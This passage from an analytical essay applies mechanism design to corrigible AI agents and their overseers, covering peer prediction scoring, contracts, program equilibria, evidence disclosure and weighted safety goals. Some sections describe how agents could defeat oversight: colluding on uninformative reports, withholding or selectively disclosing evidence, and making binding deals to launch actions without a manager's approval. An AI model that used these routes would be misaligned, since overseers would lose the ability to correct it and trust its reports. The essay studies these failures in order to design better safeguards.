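Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied a version of this method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A model called the expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, with and without another's as context. A participant scores well if its answer makes the others' answers easier to predict. To test the method, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, although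 the expert had only 135 million parameters and was never given a correct answer. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model rate the answers directly.

The scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (correlation 0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge the correlation was negative (−0.56). In another test, the scores' correlation with correctness was weakly positive for small experts and negative for the two largest. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying out candidate experts on questions with known answers, which seems essential. The participants answered exam-style questions, so the study does not show how well the method would restrain agents that have a stake in a decision and report private evidence to win an argument about it.

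### The common prior again

In the small example, both agents agree on how reliable the tests are. Without that common prior, peer prediction can reward lying. Suppose agent 1's test of campaign 2 says "bad", but agent 1 is convinced that agent 2 will report "good" whatever it finds. Agent 1 then expects a reward of −0.45 for honestly reporting "bad" and 0.31 for reporting "good". Peer prediction is therefore poorly suited to agents that simply disagree, as in the advertising game.

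Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium without a common prior if there are many participants and experts, all drawn from the same varied population. The idea is that an agent can't tailor a lie to one listener's prejudices when its score depends on a large group. Two agents from rival developers don't meet this condition on their own, though a designer could add other models to the pool.

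### Agreeing on false reports

Honesty is usually not the only equilibrium of these schemes, and agents that can talk may find the others. If Jack and Jill each value having the room painted at $120, they should not paint it. But if both report $300, the room gets painted and neither pays anything. Neither can gain by reporting truthfully instead, so the joint lie is also an equilibrium.

The next table shows what the two agents in the peer prediction example could earn together. In the middle column, the designer keeps the payments of 0.31 and −0.45. In the last column, the designer learns from experience how the agents' reports relate to each other and updates the probabilities.

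| What the agents do | Payment to each, fixed | Payment to each, updated |
|---|---|---|
| both report honestly | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| both report the opposite of what they found | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| both always say "good" | 0.31 | 0 |
| both report the result of a shared coin toss | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Updating stops the agents from profiting by always saying the same thing. This is consistent with a theorem Qiu and colleagues use, that no equilibrium gives agents a higher reward than honesty. But the theorem assumes that each report depends only on the agent's own private answer. Reports based on a shared coin toss violate that assumption, and they predict each other perfectly but contain no information about the campaign. A channel that lets agents coordinate on waiting would also let them agree on a coin toss to follow.

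Qiu and colleagues ran initial tests with four participants, some instructed to deceive. With one expert model, honest participants scored higher when only one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive ones scored higher when they made up at least half the group. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive participants shared only an instruction to deceive, and agents that could plan their answers together might do more damage.

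A designer could make collusion harder by keeping the reporting channel separate from the one agents use to coordinate, and by comparing each agent's report with that of a randomly chosen agent it can't contact. Occasional checks against known facts would help more, because agents can't agree in advance on what such a check will find. Copies of the same model are difficult to guard against, because they could arrive at the same false answer without communicating.

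### What a payment means to an AI agent

All these schemes assume that agents want the payments. For a language model, the most direct equivalent of a payment is a training reward, and Qiu and colleagues use their scores this way. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not the model wants anything. They add that the incentives would also apply to a model that reasons about how to maximise its score. A model that has not been trained on these rewards and does not reason this way, such as one that first reads about a charge in its instructions, may treat the charge as a request, a fact about the task or something to ignore.

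If designers can train an agent to care about a charge, they could presumably also train it to prefer waiting. The charge is then just one way of writing that preference into its goals. It is more precise than a general preference for waiting because a charge of 0.09 specifies how much a delay is worth.

To be that precise, the designer must know the agents' beliefs. If agent 1 expected campaign 2 to be worth −0.96 instead of −0.48, the charge would have to exceed 0.14 to stop it from acting whenever agent 2 acted. The firm could ask agent 1 what it expects before setting the charge, but agent 1 would then have a reason to understate its pessimism.

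### Paying for too much deference

A charge for acting also affects decisions that involve no other agent. With σ = β = 1, a lone agent waits if its estimate is at most 0.5, and a charge of 0.0858 raises this threshold to about 0.81. Agents with estimates between the two thresholds now wait even though they calculate that acting would be better for everyone. By the agent's estimate, the loss on each decision is at most 0.0858, but it recurs every time, and every request also takes up some of the overseer's attention.

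Rewarding agents for waiting has a worse side effect than penalizing them for acting. An agent that estimates its action's value at −0.6 would normally scrap it. Submitting the action for approval is worth about −0.03, because the overseer might approve it by mistake. A reward of 0.0858 for waiting outweighs that loss, so the agent submits the action. An agent that can choose what to propose could collect the reward repeatedly with pointless proposals. The rewards for shutting down that Soares and colleagues examined have a similar flaw.

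The firm could limit needless waiting by applying the charge only when both campaigns are under consideration, since a lone agent within its threshold needs no extra incentive. If the firm can't tell whether one or both campaigns are under consideration, a mediator would let it keep the charge small. A charge just above 0.0213 raises the lone agent's limit only to about 0.57, but with a charge that small, agent 1 has to be almost certain that agent 2 will follow the recommendation to wait.

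## Binding promises, checkable evidence and built-in honesty

Paying agents for honest reports works only if they value the payment and the designer knows how much to pay. A listener can have other reasons to believe a message. The speaker may be unable to go back on what it said, the listener may be able to check the message, or the speaker may simply prefer not to lie.

### Moving first

An agent can make its promise binding by keeping it before the other agent chooses. Suppose the agents in the advertising game choose one after the other. The first agent launches its campaign, submits it for approval or scraps it. The second sees this choice before making its own, and neither can change its choice afterwards. The manager decides once both have chosen. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a first mover might credibly signal its willingness to wait in this way, but they do not work out a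 case. The results below are unpublished and come from the unrounded payoffs of their model.

| First mover | Its choice | Other agent's best reply | First mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | act | act | −0.096 |
| agent 1 | wait | wait | 0.388 |
| agent 1 | off | wait | 0.007 |
| agent 2 | act | act | 0.096 |
| agent 2 | wait | act | 0.026 |
| agent 2 | off | wait | 0.007 |

If agent 1 goes first, both agents wait, but if agent 2 goes first, both launch. This is because only agent 1 is tempted to launch when it expects the other to wait. Going first lets agent 1 commit to waiting, whereas if agent 2 committed to waiting first, agent 1 would launch. Both agents expect a higher payoff when agent 1 goes first, so they would agree on that order.

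The good result is fragile. Once agent 1 has submitted its campaign, agent 2 prefers waiting to acting by only about 0.006. If asking the manager lowered agent 2's payoff by even 0.01, it would launch, and agent 1 would foresee this and launch too. Penalizing agent 1 by just over 0.0213 for unapproved launches would make the order irrelevant, because both agents would wait whoever went first. If the agents chose simultaneously, the equilibrium in which both act would remain even with this penalty.

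In the cyber crisis game, either side can safely go first. If one side visibly hands the decision to its overseer, the other gets a payoff of 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it also waits.

Moving first prevents false promises because the listener responds to a completed choice instead of a statement about a future one. The choice has to be irreversible, because if agent 1 could withdraw its submission after agent 2 had submitted, it would gain 0.021 by launching instead. Moving first does not stop an agent from lying about its evidence.

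### Promises that depend on the other agent's promise

Neither agent has to go first if each can bind itself to wait on condition that the other does the same. Such conditions are surprisingly hard to state. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise televisions for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. The promise "I will wait if you wait, and otherwise I will act" has the opposite problem, because two agents who both make it can keep it either by both waiting or by both acting.

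*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids the problem by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. The two programs then cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would cheat.

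The corresponding program for the advertising game waits if the other program is identical and acts otherwise. If both agents submit it, agent 1 expects 0.388 and agent 2 expects 0.401. If only one agent submits a different program, it expects at most −0.096 if it is agent 1 and at most 0.096 if it is agent 2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to wait, which neither announcements nor a mediator could achieve in this game. Both agents acting is also still an equilibrium, because an agent facing a program that always acts can do no better than act. The agents may still need to talk, at least to agree on which program to submit.

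Kalai and colleagues extend the idea to contracts, advertisements and human representatives. To avoid circular promises, they require each commitment to respond to the other player's commitment, not to that player's eventual choice. Each commitment must also specify a definite choice for every commitment the other player could make. In one example, two divorcing spouses can each represent themselves, hire a flexible lawyer or hire a tough one. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, while a tough lawyer never cooperates. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the other options, whatever the other spouse does, so both spouses hire one and reach a settlement. A player can always decline to commit and play the original game.

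If programs must be identical, two agents from different developers might both be willing to wait for each other, yet fail the test because one variable is named differently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that rely on this test "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts. One such program, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it.

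In the advertising game, the equivalent program would wait unconditionally with, say, 5% probability, and otherwise simulate the other agent's program and copy its decision. If both agents use this program, each simulation starts another until one waits unconditionally, which takes about 20 steps on average. Every earlier simulation then copies that decision, so both agents wait. A program that always acts could exploit the unconditional waiting 5% of the time, but the other agent would usually copy its decision and act too.

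### Contracts between learning agents

Agents can also agree to change their rewards. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if all agents accept it.

Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Under the proposed contract, a player who cheats a cooperator pays the cooperator 1.5, so each of them loses 1.5. Each player then does better to cooperate whatever the other does. Both accept the contract because they expect to lose 1 with it and 2 without it.

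The agents in the advertising game could sign a similar contract. Suppose an agent that launches without approval must pay the other agent 0.09 if the other waited. By the model's formulas, waiting is then each agent's best choice whatever the other does. Agent 1's expected payoff rises from −0.096 to 0.388 and agent 2's from 0.096 to 0.401, so both should sign. Since both then wait, neither ever pays. The contract has the same effect on their choices as a charge by the firm.

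Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one, agents eat apples that grow only while a river is clean, but cleaning it earns no reward. Selfish agents neglect the river, but a contract lets them reward each other for cleaning it. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts earned the highest possible total reward at every group size. In more complicated games, ordinary training sometimes failed to find good contracts, and agents did better if they first practised under randomly chosen contracts.

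Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that if one agent makes the proposals and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest possible total reward. The result can fail if several agents make proposals. Even when it holds, the proposer can keep the entire gain.

### Who enforces a promise

Tennenholtz's programs need a computer that runs them as written, and contracts between learning agents need software that gives them the agreed rewards. In the experiments, agents cannot break a contract, because the training software changes their rewards directly.

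The firm in the advertising game could provide this enforcement, but if it can force an agent to keep the promise "I will wait if you wait", it can presumably force the agent to wait, which is simpler. If it can't, a promise may be worth little. Agrawal and colleagues define acting in this example as launching a campaign by overriding the manager's kill switch, and an agent that can do that may be able to override a contract too.

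Conditional promises are more useful when nobody controls both agents, as in the cyber crisis game. Each nation can bind its own system but must convince the other that it has done so. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that an agent must show that the code it shares is the code that governs its behaviour. This is especially hard for neural networks, whose commitments may be implicit in millions of parameters. Agents trained separately by different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

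Cryptography can help with part of the problem. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a scheme in which someone irrevocably commits to secret information and later proves statements about it. A nation might use this to prove that a secret program waits under certain conditions. The other nation would still need evidence that this program was the one running the system.

### Promises to act without approval

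The same devices can bind agents to act. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to. In the advertising game, that minimum is −0.096 for agent 1 and 0.096 for agent 2. The condition is met when both agents wait, when both act, and when agent 1 scraps its campaign and agent 2 waits.

Binding promises can undo the guarantee that corrigible agents remain corrigible when values are additive. For example, two agents run campaigns with separate budgets, and their manager has β = 1. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4 and the other's to be worth 0.9, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. Because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5, each agent waits whatever the other does. Each then expects a payoff of 1.23.

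But each agent is confident enough in the other's campaign to want it launched without involving the manager. If both act, each expects 1.30. They can secure this outcome with programs that act if the other program is identical and wait otherwise. A sufficiently rich set of contracts would also lead both to act, because that gives the highest total reward. According to this calculation from the model's formulas, the group is corrigible only as long as its members cannot make binding deals.

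An overseer who allows commitments between agents should therefore limit what they can commit to. A system that accepts "I will wait if you wait" and rejects "I will act if you act" would keep the useful promises and exclude the harmful ones. This works only if the agents have no other way to bind themselves.

### Why agents might reveal everything

Binding promises do not stop agents from lying about what they know. An agent can withhold checkable evidence but cannot falsify it. Under some conditions, withholding it does not help the agent.

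Suppose an agent has tested its campaign and received a score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The manager knows that the agent has a score, and the higher she expects it to be, the larger the budget she gives the campaign. The agent wants as large a budget as possible. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If agents never showed their scores, the manager would expect a 3. An agent with a 4 or 5 would therefore show it.
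2. Silence would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, and the manager would expect a 2. An agent with a 3 would therefore show it.
3. Silence would then mean a 1 or 2, and the manager would expect 1.5. An agent with a 2 would therefore show it.
4. Only agents with a 1 would have any reason to stay silent, so the manager would know what silence meant.

Economists call this process unravelling, and DiGiovanni and Clifton credit the result to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. The manager learns every score without paying for it or demanding it, as long as she is suspicious of silence.

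### When silence still works

Unravelling stops early if the manager isn't sure that the agent has any evidence. Suppose the agent has only a 50% chance of having received a score. An agent with a 1 or 2 can then stay silent, because the manager can't tell it apart from an agent without a score. She expects about 2.6 when she hears nothing, so an agent with a 3 or more still shows its score. Unravelling also stops early if an agent loses something by showing its score. If the loss is equivalent to 0.75 points, agents with a 1 or 2 stay silent even if the manager knows that they have scores.

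A yes-or-no decision can stop unravelling. Suppose the manager approves any campaign with an expected score of at least 3. If every agent stays silent, she expects exactly 3 and approves them all. An agent with a 5 gains nothing by proving its score, and an agent with a 1 gets its campaign approved. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, but only if the manager assumes the worst about silence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines when senders can do as well by withholding evidence as they could by committing in advance to any disclosure policy. In this example they can, since every campaign gets approved. Overseers in off-switch games also make yes-or-no decisions, so they shouldn't count on unravelling.

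Agents may also run more tests than they admit to. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who announces one test, can privately run others, and then chooses which of the extra results to show. If the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to disclose selectively, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than it would by committing to its best single test. An honest agent might therefore welcome a log that records every test and that it cannot edit. The manager could also see from the log that evidence exists, and unravelling requires the manager to know this.

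Sometimes an agent has a good reason for secrecy. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing whether country 2 has a strong army. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and if country 2 is in fact strong, it refuses and they go to war. A nation in the cyber crisis game could face the same difficulty if sharing its code to prove that its system would wait also revealed how to break into it.

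### Revealing evidence only to those who reciprocate

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution combines checkable evidence with binding promises. Each player commits to reveal its information only if the other has made a matching commitment to reveal its own and to follow an agreed plan. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other. Country 2 can then admit the inspectors, because country 1 has bound itself not to attack the weak point.

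With these commitments, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself, given what it knows, including every efficient one. A mediator that relies on unverified reports often cannot achieve efficiency. In Myerson's example of a buyer and a seller, the mediator had to block one in twelve potential deals to keep the traders honest. If the traders could prove what the object was worth to them and disclose it conditionally, all beneficial deals could go ahead.

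DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that carries out such a commitment by simulating the other players' programs. It sometimes cooperates unconditionally to avoid an endless loop, so a cheat can exploit it slightly. If the chance of this is 1% at each step, the cheat can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game, according to their formula.

Sharing a program can reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy separate from its private data, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed computing environment. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything the other agent had not agreed to reveal. They acknowledge that AI systems and human institutions in 2023 lacked the transparency they assume.

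Their theorem also assumes a common prior. Agents with different priors, as in the advertising game, could each verify everything the other had seen and still think the other was wrong.

### A slight preference for honesty

Agents might also be honest by design. Even a very weak preference for honesty can change the result of a coordination game. In *Language, Meaning and Games*, Demichelis and Weibull (2008) assume that players care first about their payoffs and prefer honesty only when it does not reduce those payoffs. The players share a language with a message for each action and one message that commits the speaker to nothing.

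In Aumann's stag hunt, it can be an equilibrium for both hunters to promise to hunt stag and then hunt rabbits. Adding a preference for honesty rules this out, because a hunter who is going to hunt rabbits loses nothing by admitting it and so prefers to. The hunters could still reach the worse outcome by saying they will hunt rabbits and then doing so.

To rule this out, Demichelis and Weibull consider a large population that plays the game repeatedly. Strategies that earn more become more common. If everyone honestly announces rabbits, nobody uses the message "I will hunt stag". How players would respond to that message then has no effect on their payoffs, so their responses can drift. Once enough players would respond by hunting stag, a small group that announces stag and keeps its word earns more than everyone else, and its strategy spreads.

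Demichelis and Weibull study symmetric two-player games in which each action is the best reply to itself. They prove that in typical games of this kind, only the best outcome is stable. The cyber crisis game is of this kind if each side can only act or wait, so the result favours joint waiting. The result does not require complete honesty, because some players in a stable population may still lie.

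Heller (2013) replied in a comment with the same title that this result depends on a preference that only breaks ties, not on honesty. A tie-breaking preference for messages that are easier to pronounce would work just as well. If lying instead slightly reduces a player's payoff, a population can settle on a bad outcome in which players use every message, sending those that involve more lying slightly less often. The better strategy then has no unused message through which to spread.

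Heller's counterexample has three actions. Earlier research had shown that in games with two actions and enough different messages, only roughly efficient outcomes are stable, even if nobody minds lying. So the case for joint waiting in the cyber crisis game does not depend on honesty, but it does depend on a long history of play, which two AI systems meeting for the first time in a crisis do not have.

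### Why breaking ties is not enough in the advertising game

In the advertising game, agent 1 gains 0.021 by launching after agent 2 has believed its promise to wait. A preference for honesty that applies only when payoffs are equal cannot outweigh even this small gain. It would only make agent 1 announce honestly that it intends to act.

A real penalty for lying would help if it were greater than 0.0213 for agent 1. If only agent 1 speaks, it can promise to wait, agent 2 will wait in response, and agent 1 will keep its word. The promise has the same effect as agent 1 moving first. The same penalty would not help if only agent 2 spoke, because agent 1 would launch even if it were certain that agent 2 would wait.

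Demichelis and Weibull cite an experiment by Gneezy, which found that people tend to avoid lies that gain them little and cost someone else a great deal. By agent 2's estimates, agent 1 would be telling such a lie if it broke its promise, since this would lower agent 2's payoff from 0.401 to 0.026. But agent 1 thinks its launch benefits everyone, so only an objection to lying itself would stop it from lying.

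Lies about evidence can be harder to deter than broken promises because they vary in size. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the penalty for lying rises more and more steeply as the lie gets bigger, which discourages large lies but does little to deter small ones. A small lie may be all an agent needs. In the earlier example of an invented test, agent 1 could stop agent 2 from acting by reporting a value just 0.06 below its sincere opinion.

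### Putting deference and truthfulness above the task

A designer can avoid these comparisons by ranking honesty above anything an agent could gain from its task. Nayebi does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* and ranks deference higher still. The agent has five goals, and the example weights in the last column satisfy the proof's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1.

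| Goal | How the agent scores | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 10 |
| Access to the off switch | a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution | a penalty of up to 1 for changing which other goals remain achievable | 5 |
| Task | the value of the task itself | 1 |

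With these weights, an agent that acts instead of waiting loses 20 points on deference. At best, it could gain 12 on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, a total of 19. It can't gain any points on access to the off switch, because waiting leaves the switch intact. It therefore waits, however valuable it thinks the action is.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, leave the off switch alone, say only true things and avoid irreversible side effects. The agent does its task as well as it can within those limits. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this agent does not need to be unsure of what people want, unlike the agent in the original off-switch game. The guarantee also holds whatever the human and the AI each know. Giving the human more information therefore cannot make the agent stop asking, although it can in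 the games of Garber and colleagues.

Two further theorems cover less ideal conditions. If the agent has learned its goals imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the upper limit on the probability that it breaks a rule rises in proportion to those errors. A similar limit applies over many rounds, including when the agent launches copies of itself.

All the theorems concern one AI and one human, and the only other agents are the copies, which inherit the same five goals. Nayebi doesn't consider independent agents with their own beliefs, but we can work out how the goals would affect the advertising game. The deference score doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so it acts like a very large penalty for launching without approval. Two agents with these goals would both wait, even without communicating. If only agent 1 had them, agent 2 would still choose to wait, but if only agent 2 had them,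 agent 1 would launch.

An agent this deferential would submit an action for approval even if it were certain the action was worth −3, and an overseer with β = 1 would approve it by mistake about 5% of the time. Nayebi shows that corrigibility alone does not make an agent beneficial. The proof that people benefit also assumes that the human always refuses an action when shutting down has the higher expected value.

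The truthfulness goal covers only statements about the world and about what the AI has observed, so it rules out inventing a test result. It does not cover promises such as "I will wait", although the deference goal makes the agent wait anyway. An agent that says nothing receives the maximum score for truthfulness, so it can withhold evidence. The goal also permits misleading statements that are literally true, although the caution goal blocks those that lead towards something irreversible. Messages in the model go to the human, and a designer would have to extend the truthfulness goal to cover messages to other agents.

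Other agents would also need a way to check whether a stranger really had these goals. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, which might be enough for two agents that need to trust each other only briefly.

### Honest agents that disagree or are wrong

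Honesty does not settle a disagreement. The agents in the advertising game already know each other's opinions, so both still launch even if they state those opinions truthfully.

Honest agents can also mislead each other by being overconfident. Suppose two agents have independently tested the same action. One expects it to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, and both estimates have a true standard deviation of 1. If the agents combine them correctly, they expect a value of 0 and wait for approval. But suppose the pessimistic agent sincerely reports a standard deviation of 0.5. The optimistic agent will then give that estimate four times as much weight as its own and conclude that the action is worth about −0.29, with a variance of 0.2. For an overseer with β = 1, the threshold is now 0.1, so the optimistic agent scraps the action without asking. Punishing lies would not prevent this, but comparing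 the pessimistic agent's past estimates with the outcomes might reveal its overconfidence.

A sincere promise can also fail if the agents understand it differently, as language models sometimes seem to do. One agent might say "I will wait" and mean it will do nothing until the manager replies, while another means it will launch if it hears nothing within an hour. A shared protocol could prevent this by defining "wait" and stating what an agent must do if the manager doesn't answer.
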